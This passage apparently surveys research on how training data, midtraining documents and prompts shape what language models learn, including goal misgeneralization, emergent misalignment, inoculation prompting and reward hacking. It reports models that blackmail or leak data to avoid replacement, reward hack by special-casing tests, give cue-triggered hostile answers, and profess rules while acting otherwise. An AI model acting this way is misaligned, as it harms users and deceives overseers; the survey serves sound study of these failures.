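If the cheese is worth 1 point and the mouse goes to an empty corner, its regret is 1.

Ordinary training optimizes the average reward over all levels. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing. An agent with the wrong goal can get the highest possible reward in the other levels, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops within 0.02 of the best average, and only 1% of the levels are distinguishing, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

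Minimax regret training instead tries to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\;\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

An agent that goes to the corner has high regret in any level where the cheese is somewhere else, however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can observe the whole level, and training brings its worst regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of those levels.

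In practice, a second program, called the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries. The simpler one could only save and repeat levels from the ordinary supply, while the other could also make small random changes to them. Both estimated regret by comparing the agent's recent results on a level with either the best result so far on that level or the best possible result, calculated exactly.

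Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three maze games from one in ten to one in 100,000. The table shows roughly how many of these levels ordinary training needed.

| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
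| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The first two games differ only in what accompanies the cheese, but one needed ten times as many exceptions as the other. Salience is a plausible reason, though the experiment didn't test it. A corner that never moves may be much easier to find than cheese, while a dish is about as hard to find as the cheese.

With minimax regret training, 1% distinguishing levels was enough in the corner game for every adversary and regret estimate tested. The adversary that could change levels did best when it had exact regrets, and it still worked in all three games when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

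But exact regrets are rarely available outside such simple games. In the game with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past results. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely scored high there by chance. Its best past score was a poor estimate of what it could have achieved, so the adversary chose the wrong levels.

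The adversaries also failed if there were no distinguishing levels to find, unless their random changes could create some. The method assumes the reward is correct in these unusual levels, where designers may have thought about it least.

Rajamoney and DeJong's system also looked for situations that would expose an error, but it had to list possible errors before it could design an experiment. An adversary needs only an estimate of regret to find such situations. Training on them can correct a wrong goal without revealing why the agent acquired it, so the method's success doesn't favour either account.

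### Agents that learn to predict explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, by Lampinen and colleagues, is the most direct test of explanations in agents of this kind. Its agents chose the odd one out by whichever feature their explanations mentioned, while agents that received no explanations tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. So explanations overcame a difference in salience between features.

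The explanations may have done this by changing which features were salient to the agents. Each agent's network was trained to reproduce the explanation through an extra output, not to read it as advice. An explanation might state that an object was uniquely square, and to predict the word "square" correctly, the network has to detect squares. The part that chooses actions relies on the same internal representation, so shape should become easier for it to use as well.

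Other tests by Lampinen and colleagues fit this interpretation. In their wider set of odd-one-out tasks, explanations didn't help when the agents received them as input and didn't have to predict them. Explanations picked at random from other rooms didn't help either. A network can't predict a random explanation from the scene, so training it to do so wouldn't teach it to detect anything useful. This second result therefore doesn't show that an explanation has to give a good reason.

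The agents also knew no language when they started, so they had to learn what the words referred to from many similar explanations while they learned the task. A person can understand from a single sentence that shape matters and colour doesn't. The agents' behaviour followed the explanations, but they probably didn't use them as reasons.

In later work with a language model, explanations did help as input, probably because the model already understood the words. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a written version of the task. The prompt included four worked examples in which the relevant feature was one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to experiment to discover that a third feature, such as texture, mattered instead. It succeeded only if the examples came with explanations or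 step-by-step reasoning.

Prior knowledge of words can also misdirect reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language model agents that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In some runs, every factual question carried a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The label gave no information about whether a search was necessary. After training, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with this label and 0.9% of the same problems without it.

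Yang and colleagues then replaced the label on the factual questions with labels that suggested programming, such as the first line of a Python script. The new labels accompanied the factual questions just as reliably, but they increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The agent's existing associations therefore had a large effect on which coincidence it learned. An agent trained from scratch would have no reason other than ease of detection to treat these labels differently.

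The effect also seemed to depend on how well the agent had learned to use the tool. When the programming labels accompanied the mathematics problems, they caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. But the agent had barely improved at mathematics during training, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%.

An unnecessary search is closer to a bad habit than to a goal. It often did no harm, because the agent could ignore the results and still answer correctly, so rewarding only correct answers did little to discourage it. When Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted half a point for each one that wasn't, the unnecessary searches almost disappeared. Their comparison of labels shows that a label's meaning can affect the agent's behavior, but not how. The agent may have treated the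 web label as a sign that the question called for a search, or the label may simply have made it more likely to search.

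## Can supplied background documents change what a language model learns from the same examples?

Yang and colleagues could test only the associations their language model already had. Other researchers supply the background knowledge themselves. In alignment midtraining, which comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning, they train the model on documents about how it should behave and why. If these documents act like a domain theory, two copies of a model trained on different documents and then on the same examples should acquire different goals.

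### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with cheese preferences. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. They wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained them by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. They trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on synthetic documents about the first spec and another copy on synthetic documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed only the cheese preferences.

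The two copies generalized differently. In areas the conversations hadn't covered, such as art, transportation and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items. The second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. The copies differed only in their documents. The cheese preferences fit both values, just as Alice's two flights fit many sets of weights.

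The documents alone might have caused the whole effect, since a model trained on a lot of text about affordability may prefer cheap things whatever it learns about cheese. Li and colleagues therefore tested models trained on the documents and some general instruction data but no cheese examples. Over four training runs, these models showed the intended values less than models trained on both the documents and the cheese examples.

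That comparison doesn't rule out that the documents and the examples have separate effects that simply add together. Cream cheese is cheap and popular in America, so the examples alone might push any model slightly towards either value. To act like a domain theory, the documents have to change what the model learns from the examples, as the determination about end tables changed what the stacking program could conclude from weighing one.

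### Adding up or combining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two possibilities by training four versions of each model: one with documents and cheese examples, one with only the documents, one with only the examples, and one with neither. If $T$ is how strongly a version shows the value, the interaction is

$$I=T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{examples}}-T_{\text{documents}}+T_{\text{neither}}$$

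Suppose a model given neither the documents nor the examples prefers the cheaper item 50% of the time. The examples alone raise this to 55%, and the documents alone raise it to 65%. If the two effects add up, a model given both will prefer the cheaper item 70% of the time, and the interaction will be zero. If it prefers the cheaper item 80% of the time, the interaction is 10 percentage points, and the documents have changed what the model learns from the examples.

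Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese study as closely as they could with six models. An asterisk marks an interaction clearly above zero.

| Model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

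Documents can therefore change what a model learns from examples, but the effect was unreliable. Only Granite showed a clear interaction for both values. Llama had the largest interaction for America and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the reverse.

Much of the documents' influence was direct. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, the documents about America produced more pro-American answers without the cheese examples than with them. OLMo's interaction was still positive because the cheese examples made it less pro-American, but by a smaller amount after the documents. A smaller reduction isn't what people usually mean by a model learning the reason behind an example.

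Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't have all the original data and scoring code, so some of the inconsistency could come from their reconstruction. Even so, the cheese study seems weaker evidence for the comparison with EBL than its headline result suggests.

### The Charter and the cheapest crew

For their main experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world that the models couldn't have met in pretraining. The model works as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose crews for either of two motives:

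- **Charter.** A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. Among qualifying crews, the clerk picks the one with the fewest voyages that year, and a series of tie-breakers follows.
- **Coin.** The clerk picks the crew with the lowest total price, which leaves the most profit.

The Charter contains nothing about price, so the researchers could set prices to make the two motives lead to the same crew or different crews for any voyage. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They trained a control copy only on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned every copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same crew.

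When the two motives favored different crews, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%. Although the fine-tuning examples were identical, the documents had greatly shifted the models' choices in both directions.

This effect depended on model size and the amount of midtraining. The documents made no difference to a model with 4 billion parameters. In a model with 12 billion, the share of Charter choices rose from 18% to 65% as midtraining grew from 1 million to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words).

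The result is close to what the EBL comparison predicts, but salience could also produce it. The Charter documents discuss skill, specialties and past voyages, while the Coin documents discuss prices. The researchers told the programs that wrote the documents to present one rule without naming and rejecting the other. Each model therefore had far more exposure to the features relevant to its own rule, and those features may have been easier for it to use.

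Giving both models equal exposure to price would be fairer, but the researchers would then have to state in the Charter documents that price doesn't matter. Baines and colleagues note that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations.

### 164 contrary examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The table shows what the models did when the motives conflicted. In the remaining cases, the models chose another crew or gave an answer that the researchers' program couldn't read.

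| Documents | The 164 contrary examples favour | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | (none) | 90% | 7% |
| Charter | Cheapest crew | 13% | 82% |
| Ordinary text | Cheapest crew | 5% | 92% |
| Coin | (none) | 5% | 92% |
| Coin | Charter's crew | 38% | 46% |
| Ordinary text | Charter's crew | 77% | 9% |

The large effect of 2% of the examples is less surprising than it looks, because the other 8,028 fit both motives and so gave no evidence favoring either. All the examples that could distinguish the motives were evidence against the one the documents supported. A small share of distinguishing levels had a similarly large effect in the coin game.

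The Coin model still chose the cheapest crew more often than it chose the Charter's, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions. It chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control given the same contrary examples. The Coin documents therefore kept much of their influence, while the Charter documents kept very little. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised the Charter model's rate only from 13% to 17%.

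Before the contrary examples, the Charter model kept choosing the Charter's crew however much more that crew cost. Afterwards, it chose that crew less often as the extra cost rose, so the examples had made it sensitive to price, not just careless.

By contrast, an EBG program with the Charter as its domain theory would learn nothing from the contrary assignments, because it couldn't explain them. It would follow the Charter as before.

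The language model behaved more like a learner with a strong expectation that evidence can overturn. Suppose the documents make the Charter motive 1,000 times as likely as the Coin motive, and each contrary example is four times as probable if the Coin motive is the right one. After $k$ contrary examples, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{Charter})}{P(\text{Coin})}=1{,}000\times\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{k}$$

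Five contrary examples would be enough to reverse the odds, since together they would multiply the odds by $4^5$, or 1,024. Ambiguous examples are equally probable under both motives, so no number of them would change the odds. This calculation is only rough, because it implies that 164 examples should have outweighed the Coin documents too. Among the older systems, KBANN is a closer match than EBG because it let examples adjust its starting theory.

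### Clauses that nobody demonstrated

A developer can't demonstrate every behaviour a model will need, and much of the appeal of midtraining is that documents might cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on assignments that all followed the Charter but depended on only five of its seven clauses. The other two clauses, the weekly limit and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had deferred a voyage, appeared only in the documents.

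All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the Charter documents. On the two clauses that weren't demonstrated, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. An EBG program with all seven clauses in its theory could have applied those two without any demonstration.

About half of the Charter documents contained worked examples of clerks applying a clause. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gains shrank. They also removed every worked example from the 12-billion-parameter model's documents before fine-tuning it on ambiguous assignments. The model then followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the usual documents and 22% for the control. Much of what looks like learning from stated principles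 may therefore be learning from examples in the documents.

The researchers found a stranger result with "Python 4", a fictional version of Python in which, for instance, every line ends with two semicolons. The documents described eight new rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size used the other four less. The models may have learned to avoid those rules because the examples never used them, whereas EBG would infer nothing from a rule's absence.

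In a later run with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, the model did use the undemonstrated rules more often as training went on. But their use levelled off at about 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

### Quoting the Charter and choosing the cheapest crew

The Charter model that had received contrary examples and the one that hadn't were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed them on the seven clauses, asked them how they would choose a crew, and asked about similar decisions elsewhere, such as how to break a tie between two nurses. Both models knew the Charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following a rule to making more profit, but one followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

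A developer who only talked to the second model would probably conclude that midtraining had worked. A developer can at least read an EBL program's domain theory to see which rules the program will use, but a language model's stated principles don't reliably show which ones it will use.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between documents and behaviour. The researchers took the weight changes from midtraining a base model and added them to a version of Gemma 4 that could already follow instructions. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the Charter documents still made a clear difference. After reinforcement learning on such assignments, without written reasoning, the Charter model and the control differed by only about 8%, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. The reward fit both motives equally well, so the training method must have affected which one prevailed.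 Comparing prices may have been an easier way to earn the reward.

When the model could reason in writing before it answered, the Charter documents helped moderately, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced the benefit. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes with phrases found only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some clauses or was disregarding them.

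### From crews to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem, in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation, explaining, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it and involved no email. The comparison method used no documents but included written reasoning in the conversations.

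| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with the conversations worked far better than using either alone. With enough conversations, though, the comparison method nearly matched the combination on Qwen3-32B, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed.

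These practical gains are large, but they are weaker evidence about EBL than the cheese study, because the documents and the conversations encouraged the same behaviour. No rival set of documents gave the same conversations a different meaning.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether reasons matter by comparing three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one instead added more detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour overall, but the explanations were better at preventing the models from reinterpreting a safety policy to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

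Baines and colleagues tested how well these gains survive contrary examples by repeating the training with some of the conversations replaced by versions that violated the spec. Replacing 2% of the conversations raised the Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% raised it to 67%, close to the original model's rate. Without the documents, replacing 2% led to a rate of 65%, so the documents gave some protection. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations violated the spec.

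Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar gains for the company's model, Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a model spec, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail in a similar test from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

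Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reasons given in the fine-tuning examples. They first used about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do something harmful, and misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant declined in both sets, so the difference must come from something else in the responses. The reasons are the most likely cause, though the responses may also have been better in other ways.

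### Text about AI itself

The idea also applies to pretraining, where models learn from a lot of text about how AIs behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only this text. They then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

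| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

When prompted to behave well after identical fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

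Most of the differences were present before fine-tuning began, so these results concern the direct effect of the documents. They don't show that the documents changed what the models learned from later examples. The models were also small, and the test offered only two answers to each question.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy received 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another received the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third received neither. All three then underwent reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, but no safety training.

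The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, with smaller differences between them. In more realistic conversations, the copies given opposite documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy given neither. When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

In conversation, both sets of documents seemed to help, even though they described opposite choices in similar situations. This is hard to explain if a document matters because of what it claims. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient, however the AIs in them behaved. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, their model with extra documents about misaligned AIs was less misaligned than the one with the usual text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour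 easier for later training to target.

Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini 3 Flash, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Its researchers midtrained the model on documents describing a world in which Gemini had certain good traits, then fine-tuned it on conversations that showed those traits. In the failed attempts, midtraining frequently damaged the model's abilities, and early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers tested the model in unfamiliar situations, including one in which it played a therapist and a simulated client tried to get it to endorse delusions. Fine-tuning improved all of the safety results. Midtraining eventually improved most of them, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning.

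One of their fine-tuning mistakes would have been familiar to EBL researchers. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and every example showed it doing so appropriately. The model learned to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". All the example questions were unclear, so nothing in them showed that being unclear mattered, just as a hundred examples of flat tables couldn't teach EBG to check for a flat top.

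### Where documents help

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they tested. Documents had the clearest effects when the later examples agreed with them or were ambiguous, and when the test resembled situations in the documents. They had the weakest effects when later training favoured a different goal or when the test required behaviour that nobody had demonstrated.

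The later training may also explain some of the difference between Anthropic's results and OpenAI's. After training on their documents, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI used only reasoning tasks. But the documents also differed. Anthropic's included explanations of principles, and OpenAI's contained only stories and reports about AI behaviour. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

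Another difference is whether the documents introduce a new connection or have to override an old one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tests to earn reward without doing the task. Learning to do this can make a model misaligned much more broadly. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But when it later learned to hack, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model didn't already have, and the model adopted those views when it learned to hack.

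The control model already leaned towards the cheapest crew, so the Coin documents reinforced a preference that the Charter documents worked against. This might help explain why contrary examples weakened the effect of the Coin documents less than that of the Charter documents. However, the control's preference was weak, and Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a word to avoid the associations an existing word would have. Their documents described AIs that behaved badly in a special context marked by this word and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the word in every prompt. On a range of broader tests without the word, the model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. A model fine-tuned on the same prompts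 and examples, but without the documents, did so 41% of the time.

This is some of the best evidence that documents can change what examples teach, because the comparison model was trained on the same bad advice under the same prompts. But the method worked in a model with 120 billion parameters and not reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion, and prompts resembling those used in training could still bring out the bad behaviour. It also did no better overall than a much simpler method, which leaves out the documents and adds a prompt during fine-tuning that asks for harmful advice.

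## Can associations a language model already holds give it the wrong goal?

The associations from pretraining that O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid could mislead a model even when nobody supplies any documents. Pretraining text describes many dishonest, careless and cruel people, and a person with one of these traits often has others. If a model has learned that pattern, training it in one kind of bad behaviour might also produce the others.

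### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2026.

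They trained other models on two comparison sets, and neither set produced broad misalignment. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the original hypothesis was that the legitimate purpose explains the assistant's behaviour without the need to assume malicious intent.

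This looks a little like EBL, since the assistant's code was the same in both sets and only the available explanation differed. But the model's background knowledge could also explain the insecure code by incompetence or haste, much as the theory of senators could explain any vote, so the examples alone don't show why the model would choose malice as the explanation.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. When Betley and colleagues reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks, the 20% rate rose to 65%.

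Emergent misalignment involves the same ambiguity as goal misgeneralization. "Write insecure code", "deceive the user" and "do harm" all fit the training examples, so something other than the examples has to determine which of them the model learns. Emergent misalignment doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization exactly, though, because the training examples demonstrated bad behaviour rather than giving correct feedback, and a model that gives one hostile answer in five isn't consistently pursuing a goal.

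### Cheating that spreads

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case in November 2025. Their models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a production setting, and then became misaligned in other situations. Further training on human feedback with chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

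The models learned to cheat because training rewarded solutions that exploited the tests. That reward doesn't explain why the misbehavior spread, because nobody had rewarded the models for misbehaving elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the spread to an association between cheating and misalignment in general that the models had acquired in pretraining.

They tried to break this association by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic began to use the method in training Claude. It worked much less well when the researchers let the model cheat under the usual prompt, added the permission to the record afterwards and fine-tuned a model on the result. This suggests that the stated permission was not all that mattered.

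### Asking for the bad behaviour

The method is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it with two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way also uses Spanish and capitals when answering other questions. But when the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and left it out after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model tended to answer in Spanish without capitals.

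Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The standard training loss shows why this could happen. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the word in the training example has probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and the pressure to raise that word's score is

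$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial(\text{score})}=1-p$$

Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an English question, so the pressure is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the pressure falls to 0.1. The capitals are still improbable, so training still teaches them.

The instruction doesn't have to justify the behaviour for this mechanism to work. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, even though it explains the code as malicious. The models still learned to write the insecure code. A prompt that mentioned coding but not the flaws didn't help, so the prompt does have to account for the behaviour.

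The same prompt also worked on a data set in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers were harmless, yet training on them produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes didn't. Tan and colleagues explain this by saying that the model "perceives" malign intent in the data. If so, this is the best candidate for a false belief in any of these experiments, because unpopular taste is poor evidence of malice. Alternatively, the model could have learned to be contrary or unusual, which for an AI assistant includes being unhelpful and hostile.

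Another of their experiments changed the background association itself. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of these prompts attached. "You are Bob" now kept the model from learning to speak Spanish in general about as well as a direct instruction would. It had no such effect before the first stage. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing capitals.

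The training examples and the prompt were the same in both cases, so what the model already associated with Bob determined what it learned from them. What an EBL program learns depends similarly on its domain theory. But the first stage taught the association by example, and it may have only made Spanish more probable after Bob's name, which doesn't require the model to believe anything about him.

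### When accurate labels fit the wrong rule

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four tasks in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Two of the tasks come closer to goal misgeneralization. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others 2 or less. The model could therefore learn to look for mentions of ambiance. In the other task, the user proposed an answer to a mathematics problem and the assistant confirmed it. The user was always right in training, so "agree with the user" fitted the data as well as "agree with correct answers".

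When the model was told during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, it relied on ambiance less afterwards. On reviews with the pattern reversed, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by learning the misleading pattern. Most training prompts that presented the user as correct likewise made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later. The designers had to know which wrong rule to name, because prompts that named a different feature of the reviews, such as food, worked much worse.

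If surprise is what matters, prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in all four tasks, ranging from 0.57 for both agreeing with users and reward hacking to 0.90 for the reviews. In one clear exception, none of their prompts made an untuned Qwen model reward hack before training, yet the prompts still reduced the hacking it learned. The prompts may have made hacks somewhat more probable without making them common enough to appear.

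Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. A learner that used the instruction as a reason should have treated the two wordings alike.

### Misalignment that waits for a cue

An EBL program that used the prompt in its explanation would make the prompt a condition of the learned rule, so it would learn to write insecure code when someone asks for it. Language models also seem to learn a condition, but an inaccurate one. To test models that looked safe on ordinary questions, Dubiński and colleagues added cues from the models' training data.

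| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer formatted as code) |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% (answer formatted as code) |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% (request for class materials) |
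| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% (request for class materials) |

The third row weakens Betley and colleagues' comparison. The legitimate purpose hadn't entirely prevented GPT-4.1 from learning the broader misbehaviour. It returned when a question mentioned a class, even though that cue included a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors.

In a further experiment, researchers trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" attached. The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when they were given this prompt, and rarely or never when there was no such prompt. But many also did so when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses most of the same words.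 This is strong evidence that the models had learned to respond to something in the prompt's wording and had not understood the prompt as the reason for the earlier answers.

### Right answers for suspicious reasons

Inoculation adds an explanation for bad behaviour. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did nearly the reverse by removing the prompt that had shaped good answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test, which a program could pass only by treating the test's input as a special case. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the input, and 28% of its answers did so.

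The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked many by hand, and were left with 146 examples. They then replaced the prompt with a neutral one and fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning and answers. Every final answer was correct, and the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. The model still cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, cheating fell.

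The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In one case, the model considered working around the incorrect results, decided to "implement the correct logic first", and did. Training rewarded the whole text, including the reasoning, so it strengthened the habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests.

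GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same texts. Perhaps the honest endings affected them more than the discussion of tests did. But every model cheated more after training with the neutral prompt than after training with the original one.

This result bears more directly than the others on whether reasons matter, because anyone checking only the final answers would have missed the problem. It isn't a standard case of goal misgeneralization, since the training and test problems didn't differ. It also doesn't show that the model used the reasoning as an explanation. The model may just have learned to write similar reasoning, which then led to similar actions. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help settle this, but Azarbal and colleagues hadn't tried it.

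Dubiński and colleagues found that including innocent reasoning in training answers can reduce misalignment. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that presented the errors as a game. When they later used the same prompt with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning, which could refer to the game.

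### Perhaps the general lesson is easier

Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer a rival explanation that needs no judgement about intent. In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (2025), they argue that training makes a model misaligned in general, rather than only on the training topic, because the general solution fits the data better with a smaller change to the model. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

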